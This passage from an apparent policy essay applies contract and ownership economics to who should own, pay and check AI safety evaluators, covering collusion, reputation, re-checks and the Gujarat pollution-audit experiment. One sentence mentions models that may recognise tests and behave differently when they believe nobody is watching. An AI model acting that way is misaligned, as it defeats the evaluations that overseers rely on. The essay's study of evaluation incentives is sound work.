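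Even the case against mutual vetoes depends on what the parties invest in. Hart and Moore assume that people invest in their own skills, which they take with them when they leave, but software stays behind. Suppose the developer controls the tools and could get value of 4*e* from them after dismissing the evaluator. The two would then bargain over only the remaining 8*e*, so the evaluator would expect 4*e* and choose an effort of 2, and the surplus would drop to 20. A mutual veto would stop the developer from using the tools alone and bring the surplus back to 27. Hart and Moore concede in a note that joint ownership may be better when two people build a physical asset together, because a sole owner would keep all the proceeds.

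A good fallback can also tempt people to waste effort improving it. *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) gives an example in which a man chooses how much to invest in working with a partner. He creates a surplus of 16 as sole owner of the asset, but only 14 under a mutual veto. Suppose he can also spend effort making the asset more valuable to outsiders but not to his partner. As sole owner he does this to strengthen his bargaining position, and the surplus falls to 11. Under a mutual veto he would gain too little from it, so the surplus stays at 14. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) cite several other models in which people invest better after losing an asset. An evaluator that owned its tools might likewise spend months adapting them for future clients instead of looking for flaws in the model it was hired to test.

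The objection to vetoes weakens further when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. The evaluator may then put in the best level of effort, and the developer may pay for it fairly, because each wants the relationship to continue. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, showed that an arrangement that works badly in a single deal can be useful in repeated ones. It makes a breakdown more harmful to the parties, which discourages cheating, but it also increases what a party can gain by cheating.

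Both effects appear in the worked example. Under a mutual veto, an evaluator that put in an effort of 6 and then had to haggle would be 9 worse off than if it had put in 3. If it controlled its tools, the same effort would leave it only 1 worse off than if it had put in 5. A breakdown would leave the pair 9 worse off in every later round under the veto, and 1 worse off under the evaluator's control. The veto increases the temptation and the punishment by the same amount, so with these numbers neither arrangement makes cooperation easier to sustain.

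Halonen-Akatwijuka found that joint ownership is best when investment is inelastic, meaning that people's effort responds little to the share they expect. If the parties can renegotiate ownership after a breakdown, the punishment for the breakdown is milder, but joint ownership is still best in a wide range of cases. In her working paper *Reputation and allocation of ownership* (1995), she adds that ownership doesn't matter if the parties are very patient.

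Blonski and Herbold explain the benefit of joint ownership differently. They think partners who fall out normally separate rather than keep dealing with each other on bad terms. Joint owners who separate have to haggle over who keeps what, and the prospect of that cost helps to keep them together. On this account, joint ownership suits patient partners when haggling is costly, even where an extension of Halonen-Akatwijuka's model would favour a single owner. Developers that shared a secret set of tests might be such partners. If they separated, each would still know the questions, so they could not simply divide the tests between them. But joint ownership would make their cooperation last without making it strict, and it could equally help them to go easy on one another.

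Experiments have also favoured joint ownership. Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, in *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*, found that ownership affected investment, as the theory predicts, and that participants usually arrived at the most efficient arrangement. But that arrangement was joint ownership, which the theory advises against. They attribute its efficiency to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that some people have. Evidence from real companies is less direct. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, surveys studies of international trade and calls them suggestive of the theory's relevance. The claim that a person's fallback affects how much he invests therefore has better support than the advice to avoid joint ownership. Neither the experiments nor the trade studies concerned evaluators.

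### Findings that everyone can use

In the examples so far, people benefit from an investment only if they take part in the deal. But a hospital or a rival developer can use published safety findings without paying. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be kept from using it.

Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, showed that this changes who should be in control. In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children but cannot make the improvement itself. The total benefit of 6 exceeds the cost. But if the government owns the school, the charity has no reason to pay, because once the government has made the improvement, it will keep the better school running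 for its own sake and the charity will get its 5 anyway. The government foresees that it would spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't make the improvement.

If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to finish the project, and without a deal neither gets anything. They split the 6 equally, so the charity pays the government 2. The government receives 3 in value and money and spends only 2, so it makes the improvement. Besley and Ghatak's general result is that the party that values a public good more should own it, even if the other party does all the investing. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* reaches the same conclusion under a different bargaining rule.

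The developer of a frontier model may resemble the government in this example. Only the developer can open its systems for a thorough test, but it may value the published result much less than the public does. If so, a public body or a nonprofit devoted to safety would be the better owner of the evaluation, even if it had less technical skill. The usual argument for government evaluators relies instead on their authority or their expertise in national security.

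The argument has demanding conditions. The public body would need money to reward the developer for its help and would have to be willing to let an unfinished evaluation lapse. Besley and Ghatak assume that the charity cannot hand over the school once the government has invested. If it could, the charity would let the government finish the work, gain 5 instead of 3, and pay nothing. The government would foresee this and refuse to invest. A public body that let the developer complete the evaluation alone whenever negotiations failed would lose its bargaining power in the same way.

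Besley and Ghatak also find cases in which a different owner is better. When the party that cares less makes the more important investment, joint ownership can be best, because it removes the bargaining advantage that would exist if the keener party were the owner. A developer's cooperation may well matter more to an evaluation than the public body's contribution, so this result could support a board on which both had a veto. If a project mostly produces private benefits, such as lower running costs, the investor should own it. An evaluation used mainly to help a developer debug its model would fit that case better than one written for the public.

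Disagreement about what to build also complicates the choice of owner. Besley and Ghatak consider a government and a charity that both want a good school, but one wants it to be religious and the other secular. The owner decides, so the other party cares less about the result and invests less. An evaluation body could have the same problem if the developers wanted it to study only biological weapons and the public wanted it to study jobs as well.

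These results also change when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. In *Reputation and Ownership of Public Goods*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis found that the best owner then depends on how strongly investment responds to rewards, as well as on who values the good most. In a 2015 version of the work, they examined common ownership, under which no owner can exclude another. Common ownership does best when investment responds little to the share each party expects. A published test that any laboratory may run comes close to common ownership, although developers could then train their models to pass the test.

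### Five members and a stricter test

A joint body that decides by majority avoids the deadlock of mutual vetoes, but its decisions depend on how many members gain, regardless of how much. For example, five developers might vote on a stricter test. Three would lose 1 each from slightly later launches, and two would gain 5 each from greater customer trust. The test would lose by 3 votes to 2, although it would have given the five developers a combined net gain of 7.

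The two supporters could solve the problem by paying each opponent 2, which would leave every member better off. But the opponents would have a reason to exaggerate their losses to get more, and competition authorities might investigate rivals who paid for one another's votes. A majority could also pass a rule whose losses exceed its gains. Three large developers that gained 1 each could impose a rule that cost two small ones 5 each, much like the cartel that the head of Cohere warned of.

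Stock exchanges have faced a similar choice between control by members and control by an outside owner. *The Governance of Exchanges* (Hart and Moore, 1996) compares the two forms, which differ in who holds the residual rights of control. According to its abstract, a members' cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition increases and as the members' interests become more skewed.

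*Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) explains when cooperatives and outside owners make good decisions. In a cooperative, the median voter decides. This is the member whose preferences fall in the middle, and they may want something quite different from the average member. But if all the members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one. An outside owner does well under perfect competition, but otherwise tends to suit the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, and neglect the average one.

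A contracted evaluator with its own owners resembles the outside owner in this model. It may pay most attention to the client most ready to leave, which could be the developer looking for the easiest test. The field has too few evaluators for competition to correct this reliably. A jointly owned body has the cooperative's weakness. Frontier developers probably agree on some matters, such as a common format for reporting incidents, since an accident at one company could bring stricter laws for all. They are less likely to agree on the score at which a model counts as dangerous, because one of them will usually be closer to it than the others. Members could reasonably vote on the reporting format and leave the threshold to directors they did not appoint.

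In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann made collective decisions central to his explanation of why different enterprises have different kinds of owners. He counted the cost of reaching these decisions among the main costs of ownership. It includes the time owners spend arguing and the losses when one faction gets its way. The cost is low when owners have similar interests, as farmers who sell the same crop through a cooperative do, and it rises as their interests diverge. However, Blonski and Herbold cite Hansmann for the point that joint ownership is much more common in business than people generally suppose.

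By Hansmann's reasoning, adding open-source developers, public representatives and foreign governments to a joint body's board would make its decisions slower and more contentious. The narrow board that the three founding companies could set up alone would be easier to run, but it would also be the least likely to notice harm to anyone outside those companies.

### The people who are not parties

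All these models rank arrangements by how much they produce for the parties bargaining over them. The people a dangerous AI model could hurt have no part in the bargaining between a developer and its evaluator. Besley and Ghatak acknowledge a similar limit in their case of a government and a charity. The arrangement those two prefer may be bad for society if the government cares too little about public welfare, or if an overzealous charity pushes it to provide too much.

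Hart and Moore's model gives no reason to deny board representation to members of the public whom an unsafe AI model could harm. Hart and Moore do conclude that outside parties should have no control, because such parties would take a share of the gains and so weaken everyone else's reason to invest. But they define an outside party as someone whose fortunes do not depend on the others at all, and these people do not fit that definition.

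Suppose that, in the earlier example, each unit of the evaluator's effort also brings people outside the agreement a benefit of 4. The best level of effort is then 8, which would produce a total surplus of 64. An evaluator that controls its tools still chooses 5. This gives the two parties a surplus of 35 out of a possible 36, but the total surplus, including the public's benefit, is only 55. Even with a perfectly enforceable contract, the parties would choose an effort of 6, for a total surplus of 60. Moving control from one party to the other cannot close the remaining gap, because neither has a reason to count the public's benefit. Somebody would have to pay for the additional effort on the public's behalf, or require it by law.

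The effort might also harm the public. The developer and the evaluator could put it into tools that get models through testing faster by skipping the slow searches for rare dangers. Suppose the tools are still worth 12*e* to the two of them, but each unit of effort now harms everyone else by 14. The best level of effort for society is then zero. With mutual vetoes, the evaluator chooses 3 and society as a whole loses 15. If the evaluator controls its tools, it chooses 5 and society loses 35, so evaluator control, which gave the parties the most, now does the most damage to society.

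## Paying for findings that no court can check

A public fund could pay an evaluator for the extra effort that neither the evaluator nor the developer has a reason to make, but the fund would need some way to tell whether the evaluator had made it. The simplest plan, a bonus for every year in which a model causes no serious harm, would be unreliable because serious harm is rare, may come long after the evaluation, and is hard to trace to a cause. If an attacker used a model to break into a hospital's network two years after the model's release, the developer could blame the hospital's security, the attacker's own skill or a different model.

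Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish facts that nobody can observe from facts that the parties can observe but cannot prove to a court. Evaluation involves both. An evaluator and a developer may both know that the evaluator rushed but be unable to prove it, and neither may know whether the model is safe.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either should be only 51% sure that it is careful after one year without a serious accident, and only 60% sure after ten such years.

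A bonus for quiet years would therefore have to be very large. If being careful costs $2 million a year and raises the chance of earning the bonus from 95% to 99%, the bonus has to be at least $50 million before care pays for itself. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) proves a more general version of this. In its model, a company receives a share of the value it creates, or nothing if harm occurs, and can secretly skip a costly safety step. If the chance that skipping the step causes harm is smaller than the cost of the step divided by the most value the company could be expected to create, no share is large enough to make the company take it. For a $2 million step in a project worth $50 million, that threshold is 4%, and if the chance of harm is lower than that, somebody has to inspect.

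Evaluators can run a model many times instead of waiting for accidents. If the model fails with probability *f* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *n* is 300 and *f* is 1%, so 300 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%. When there are no failures, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

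Even one failure in 10,000 tasks may be too many. At that rate, a model that carried out 10 million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times daily. If each trial lasts an hour and the evaluator can run 100 at once, 30,000 trials also take twelve and a half days without a break. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

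The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. An evaluator that ran 300 tasks 100 times each would have 30,000 results, but if the model always handled a given task the same way, they would provide little more evidence than 300 results. Even independent trials would mean less if the model recognised them as tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, fears that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

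### Rewards for what can be counted

Because safety is hard to measure, a client might pay for something countable, such as the number of tests completed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that such a reward can be worse than none. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to respond by drilling the tested skills and neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

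In the formal version, a builder divides his attention between finishing on time and working carefully, and the homeowner can measure only the first. The job is worthless without care. Attention to one task leaves less for the other, so any bonus for punctuality draws the builder entirely away from careful work. The homeowner does best by paying a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work as the client wishes. Real builders may take pride in careful work, in which case a small bonus would do less damage than in the model.

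An evaluator has a similar choice between running scripted tests and searching for dangers nobody has thought of. A developer that pays for each completed test will get scripted tests, and one that pays for each flaw found will probably get a long list of minor flaws. A fixed fee avoids both problems, which is a good reason for the AI Evaluator Forum's rule that payment should never depend on findings. But a fixed fee still leaves the evaluator free to do what the client wants, and a developer with a launch date may want a short search.

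Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other ways to protect work that is hard to measure. The client can give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker rewards. A developer could pay one firm for each automated test and pay another a flat fee for open-ended red-teaming. The client can also restrict what else the worker does. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands in working hours, because each lost sale costs her money, but somebody on a fixed salary has no such reason to return to work. An evaluator on a fixed fee might likewise need limits on its consulting business, at least to keep its best people on the evaluation.

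The same reasoning predicts that companies will use employees for work that is hard to measure and independent contractors for work that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the American electronics industry, where the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force. This seems to favour a jointly owned body with salaried staff over outside firms that compete for fees. But salaried staff do what their employer wants, which helps the public only if the employer wants a thorough search, and developers running the body might not.

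### Saving money by testing less well

A fixed fee also gives an evaluator a reason to cut spending, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this incentive in private prisons. A company that runs a prison for a fixed price can hire fewer or less qualified guards without breaking its contract, since the contract cannot describe every aspect of a well-run prison. A public prison manager would need the government's permission to make the same change.

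The model covers improvements as well as cuts. In an invented example of a cut, an evaluator could spend $100,000 working out how to replace human red-teamers with automated tests. The change would save $300,000 but make the evaluation worth $280,000 less to its client. An outside contractor can make the change without asking, so it gains $200,000. The client loses $280,000, leaving the two of them $80,000 worse off in total. An employee would need the owner's approval and could expect at most half of the $20,000 net saving, so the employee would not spend the $100,000.

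Suppose another $100,000 would produce a better search method worth $240,000 to the client. The contractor would negotiate a price for it and could expect half, or $120,000, so it would develop the method. An employee whom the owner could partly do without might get only $60,000 and wouldn't develop it. The gain from the contractor's good idea exceeds the loss from its bad one, leaving a joint gain of $60,000. But if the method were worth only $180,000, the contractor wouldn't develop it either, and the client would be better off with an employee.

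In Hart and colleagues' model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting works best when cutting costs does little harm to quality. Keeping the work in-house is better when the harm nearly cancels out the savings, as long as improvements matter little or employees have as much reason to make them as contractors do. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes part of the explanation for public managers' weak incentives. It attributes them to the managers' lack of control and softer budgets, whereas Hart and colleagues also assume that public managers are easier to replace.

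In AI evaluation, contracts for automated question sets are probably safe, because a client can specify the questions and rerun them. Open-ended red-teaming is much more like running a prison, because a contract can't fully specify the quality of the work. An evaluator could send junior staff, stop after the easy attacks, and still deliver a report that meets every term of the contract.

The prison model assumes that the buyer is a government that minds when quality falls. A developer that buys an evaluation may not mind a weaker test, because it is less likely to delay a launch. Requiring the owner's approval for cheaper methods protects quality only if the owner would refuse methods that lower it. The case for in-house provision therefore supports a public evaluator, or a joint body whose directors answer to the public, far more than a body run by developers. Hart and colleagues also warn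 that politicians who take bribes may contract out too much, and those who reward public-sector unions too little.

AI evaluation has neither perfect competition nor customers who can judge quality for themselves. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers have exactly the right incentives if a market has both. Competition usually solves the problem of poor quality because customers leave a supplier who cuts corners.

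### Deals between the evaluator and the developer

Besides saving effort, the evaluator might agree with the developer to hide what it found. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) considered organisations in which someone at the top relies on a supervisor to report on the people below. If the supervisor and those people form a coalition, the supervisor may supervise much less and report less to the top.

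Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment to stop looking. In AI evaluation, the second would be harder to detect because it leaves no suppressed finding for a whistleblower to reveal. A German scandal over tests for BSE, a fatal cattle disease, came close to this second type. In January 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests. The laboratory mainly wanted to cut costs, according to Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, but the meat producers knew the testing was sloppy.

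Developers are unlikely to bribe an evaluator with cash, but they can offer consulting work, free computing power or an early contract renewal. These favours are worth less to the evaluator than they cost the developer, and Strausz includes this loss in his model. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million if a dangerous result stayed out of a report, and every dollar it spends on favours is worth 40 cents to the evaluator. The evaluator can then gain at most $4 million by hiding the result. If a ban on other business with the developer leaves only favours worth 10 cents on the dollar, that maximum falls to $1 million.

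A public fund could try to outbid the developer by paying the evaluator more than $4 million to disclose the result. But evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate dangers, and the fund would need experts to check every claim. Making favours harder to deliver is cheaper. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, find that the cost of colluding also depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how strongly the supervisor dislikes risk.

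Publishing less detail may also discourage bribery. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is harder to capture if it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes it is offered. If the best available label only places a model in the safer half, a developer gains less from a false label than it would from a false perfect score. Withholding detail conflicts with the Forum's demand that evaluators publish their findings in full. Full publication also protects against bribery, since other experts can look for mistakes. A simple public label would be a poor substitute unless a second evaluator could see all the evidence.

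Tirole's theory assumes that someone at the top wants the truth, but neither form of AI evaluation necessarily has such a person. When a developer hires its own auditor, the client is also the company being examined. In a jointly owned body, the members can vote to drop an awkward test, with no need for a secret payment. Only an outside authority with its own reasons for wanting the truth, such as a public supervisor or a neutral fund, would fill the role that the theory assumes.

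### Promises that no court enforces

Two organisations can keep a promise that no court would enforce. Economists call such a promise a relational contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the parties enforce it themselves, for instance by ending a valuable relationship if the other side cheats.

Suppose a developer promises an evaluator a $3 million bonus for thorough work. Both can tell whether the work was thorough, but a court can't. If the developer breaks its promise, the evaluator will never trust it again, and the developer will lose cooperation worth $500,000 a year. If the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, all future cooperation is worth nine times one year's, or $4.5 million, so it pays the bonus. If the cooperation were worth only $300,000 a year, the total would be $2.7 million and the developer wouldn't pay.

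In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) showed that ownership changes the temptation to break such a promise. If the developer owns the evaluator's work, it can keep the work and refuse to pay the bonus. If the evaluator owns it, the developer can't take it without paying, but the evaluator may be tempted to sell it elsewhere. A company that buys its supplier therefore cannot keep the old incentives just by promising the supplier's staff the same bonuses.

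A long relationship could lead a contracted auditor to do work that no clause can describe, such as following up a strange result on the last day. But long relationships can equally lead auditors to be lenient in return for renewals, or members of a joint body to be lenient with one another. Relational contracts help the parties to them, who usually don't include the public.

### When honesty pays

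An evaluator does have one informal understanding with the public, which is that people will believe its reports until they catch it lying. Its reputation is then worth the profits it would lose if they stopped. If the evaluator earns a profit of π each year and discounts each year by a factor of δ, its future profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). If the chance of discovery is *p*, honesty pays as long as

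gain from leniency < *p* × δπ/(1 − δ).

With π = $2 million and δ = 0.9, the future profits are worth $18 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the evaluator will refuse any favour worth less than $1.8 million. At 50%, it will refuse anything below $9 million. An evaluator that discounts the future more heavily, perhaps because its founders hope to sell it soon, is much easier to tempt.

| Chance of discovery | Limit when δ = 0.9 | Limit when δ = 0.7 |
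|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 million | $0.47 million |
| 50% | $9 million | $2.3 million |
| 100% | $18 million | $4.7 million |

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) makes the same kind of comparison for credit rating agencies. An agency inflates its ratings when its fee is larger than the future profits it expects to lose by being caught. Investors can catch it only if the investment fails, and the paper assumes that investors can then tell a lie from an honest mistake. The paper calls this assumption "somewhat extreme", and it would be more extreme for AI. A danger that an evaluator missed may never come to light, and if it does, the evaluator can point out that it had only four days. The chance of discovery may therefore be nearer 10% than 50%, or lower.

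The formula also leaves out the profits an evaluator can lose by being honest. Suppose its only client accounts for all $18 million of its expected future profits. If a strict report carries a 20% chance of being dropped and a lenient one a 10% chance of exposure, honesty costs $3.6 million in expected profits and leniency costs $1.8 million. The evaluator would have a reason to be lenient even if the developer offered no favour. If it had five equal clients and a strict report put only one of them at risk, honesty would cost $720,000, while leniency would still cost $1.8 million because exposure would put all five at risk. A rule that no developer may provide more than a fifth of an evaluator's income could therefore do more to encourage honest reports than an appeal to professional ethics.

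Strausz found that reputation works better when one certifier has most of the market. In his model, sellers bring goods worth between 0 and 1 to buyers, who learn the quality only after using them. If inspection costs the certifier nothing and it charges a fee of 0.25, sellers with goods worth more than 0.5 pay for a certificate, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller. The other goods sell uncertified for their average value of 0.25. The owner of a worthless good would therefore pay up to 0.75 for a false top grade. Buyers always discover a lie, so *p* is 1. If the certifier would receive the bribe's full value, it refuses the bribe when δ is at least about 0.86. If half the value is lost in the transfer, a δ of 0.75 is enough.

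If the certifier had to share the market, it would expect fewer future fees, but the largest bribe from a single seller would be the same, so it would need to charge more to stay honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly and that certifiers sometimes have to charge more than an ordinary monopolist would. In the example, raising the fee from 0.25 to 0.29 makes honesty easier, mainly because uncertified goods then sell for more and a false certificate adds less to their price. The effect is tiny with these numbers, but it is a reason to be wary of developers who bargain hard over evaluation fees.

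This seems to favour a single shared evaluator, which would have more to lose than any of several small ones, but only if each seller is too small to influence it. If three developers provide all the work, each has great influence, and if they also govern the evaluator, they can relax its standards together. They could also replace a discredited body with a new one under another name, whereas the owners of an independent firm would lose the business they had built.

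Bolton and colleagues also found that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can ask both and publish only the better rating. This can mislead people even if every agency is honest. Suppose an honest evaluator has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model by mistake. If the developer hires two evaluators whose mistakes are independent and publishes only the better report, the chance of a false pass rises to 36%, and with three evaluators it rises to 49%. The same evaluators would protect the public if the developer had to publish all their reports.

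Ratings inflation gets worse in booms, according to Bolton and colleagues, because more investors take ratings at face value and fewer investments fail. It also gets worse when a client brings more business. They propose making issuers pay before they see the rating, disclosing every rating that an agency produces, and having someone oversee the agencies' methods. Oversight matters because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to invest in accuracy.

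After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Strausz argues that this may have made capture more likely, because auditors who expect to earn less in future have less to lose by cheating. His argument holds if an auditor would lose its consulting income by being dishonest. But Accenture could lose income from its joint business with Anthropic by being honest, so the Forum's condition still makes sense there.

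### Terms that a court can check

Contracts can cover what an evaluator does and receives, even if they cannot cover whether the model is safe. A court can read access logs, count days and compare a report with the plan the parties signed. The table lists terms that either form of evaluator could use, though a joint body would put them in its membership rules.

| Term | What a court could check | What could still go wrong |
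|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the evaluator could use the agreed model, logs and documents | The developer leaves out a record that nobody knew to ask for |
| Hours | How many days the evaluator had, and how many experts it sent | The experts spend the time on easy tests |
| Methods | Whether the evaluator followed its written plan or explained its changes | The plan misses a new danger |
| Publication | Whether every commissioned report appeared on time | The evaluator writes so vaguely that readers learn little |
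| Re-checks | Whether a second evaluator examined a random sample | Both evaluators use the same weak method |

These terms are also measured tasks, so the multitasking problem returns if a client attaches bonuses to them. The terms work better as minimum requirements, because an evaluator that must spend at least 20 days gains nothing by recording 30. A bonus for each day would give it a reason to prolong the work.

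Re-checks are especially useful because they can expose a lenient report without waiting for an accident. Suppose accidents and leaks would expose a lenient report 10% of the time. If a second evaluator re-examines one report in five and notices leniency half the time, the total chance of exposure rises to 19%. In the earlier example, this nearly doubles the limit, from $1.8 million to $3.4 million. The second evaluator must not depend on the same client, or it may be lenient as well. Researchers have tried random re-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, so there is field evidence about them as well as theory.

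Fallah and Jordan show how inspections can replace very large payments to the developer. In the earlier example, the project is worth $50 million and the safety step costs $2 million. If skipping the step causes harm only 1% of the time, no share of the project's value would persuade the developer to take it without inspections. If the developer receives half the value and loses it when an inspector catches it skipping the step, random inspections about 7% of the time are enough. If it receives the whole value, 3% is enough. In their model, inspectors always discover whether the developer took the step. If they noticed a skipped step only half the time, they would have to inspect twice as often.

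Inspectors with a limited budget may concentrate on companies that are cheap to inspect. In one of Fallah and Jordan's examples, the companies differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the inspector's best choice is to skip many of the expensive ones. A developer could therefore escape scrutiny by keeping confusing records. Contracts and membership rules could prevent this by requiring a common format for logs, or by charging developers for the extra time that disorderly records require.

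A fund could also create a result that a court can check. It could give evaluators a model with a hidden flaw that its makers had deliberately planted, and see who found it. The fund would know the right answer, so it could pay for correct findings without waiting for real harm. But if the test flaws were all of one kind, evaluators would learn to look mainly for that kind.

### Making the parties reveal what they know

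Some economists think courts could enforce far more than they can observe. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that a contract may not need to describe every future event. If the parties can foresee how much each possible outcome might be worth to them, they can agree on a procedure that later makes it costly to lie about what happened.

Suppose a thorough evaluation is worth 10 to a developer and a hurried one is worth 4. Both parties know which kind it was, but a court doesn't. Under the contract, the developer states whether the evaluation was thorough. If it says yes, it pays 8. If it says no, it pays 3, unless the evaluator challenges the statement. After a challenge, the developer pays a fine of 5 and gets an offer to buy the results for 7. If it buys them, the evaluator receives both the price and the fine. If it declines, the evaluator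 gets nothing and pays a fine of 5.

If a developer lied by calling a thorough evaluation hurried, the evaluator would challenge it. The developer would pay the fine and then buy the results, because they are worth more than 7. It would lose 2 overall, whereas telling the truth would have gained it 2. If the evaluation really was hurried, the developer would decline the offer, so the evaluator has no reason to challenge. Both sides do best by being honest, and the court only has to check what they said and paid.

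Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that such procedures can fail if the parties are even slightly unsure what the other knows. In the example, an evaluator that challenges the developer receives 12 if the developer lied and loses 5 if the developer was sincere, while one that doesn't challenge receives a certain 3. The evaluator should therefore challenge only if it thinks a lie is at least 47% likely. If it normally expects honesty, it may conclude that the developer noticed a real fault in the work, and so not challenge. Once the developer realises this, lying becomes profitable.

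AI evaluation adds the difficulty that developers and contracted auditors may want to tell the same lie, such as that a hurried evaluation was thorough, and then neither would challenge the other. Members of a jointly owned body are rivals, so they might be more willing to challenge one another's claims, although they could also agree to cancel the fines. And these procedures can reveal only what at least one party knows. They might show that an evaluator rushed or that a developer withheld a document, but not whether a model is safe if nobody knows.

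## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Economic theory predicts that auditors will be lenient with clients who can drop them, but not how lenient. The best measurement comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers compared auditors' reports with what was actually in the smoke and waste water.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

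*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these safeguards had failed. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering two years of audits, 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233 to a new system with four parts:

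- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

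To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also arranged surprise re-checks at some of the plants still using it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. In the re-checks, 59% of readings were above the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range. If this cluster had existed because some plants clean up only as much as the law requires, the re-checks would have found it too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

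The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported a suspiciously high share of particulate readings just below the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the re-checks).

Nine of the audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When working under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An AI evaluator's good record under one set of terms is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another. For example, METR's critical reports on companies that do not pay it would not show how it would treat a paying client.

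About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Several very dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine and preferred the higher figure.

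The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because mainly the worst polluters cut their emissions. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities over 70% of the time when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% above the limit.

### Which of the four changes worked

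Every plant in the new system had an auditor who was randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to possible re-checks, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of these changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. Advocates of a compulsory fund for AI evaluators can therefore cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence for the whole package, but not for pooled payment alone.

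Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

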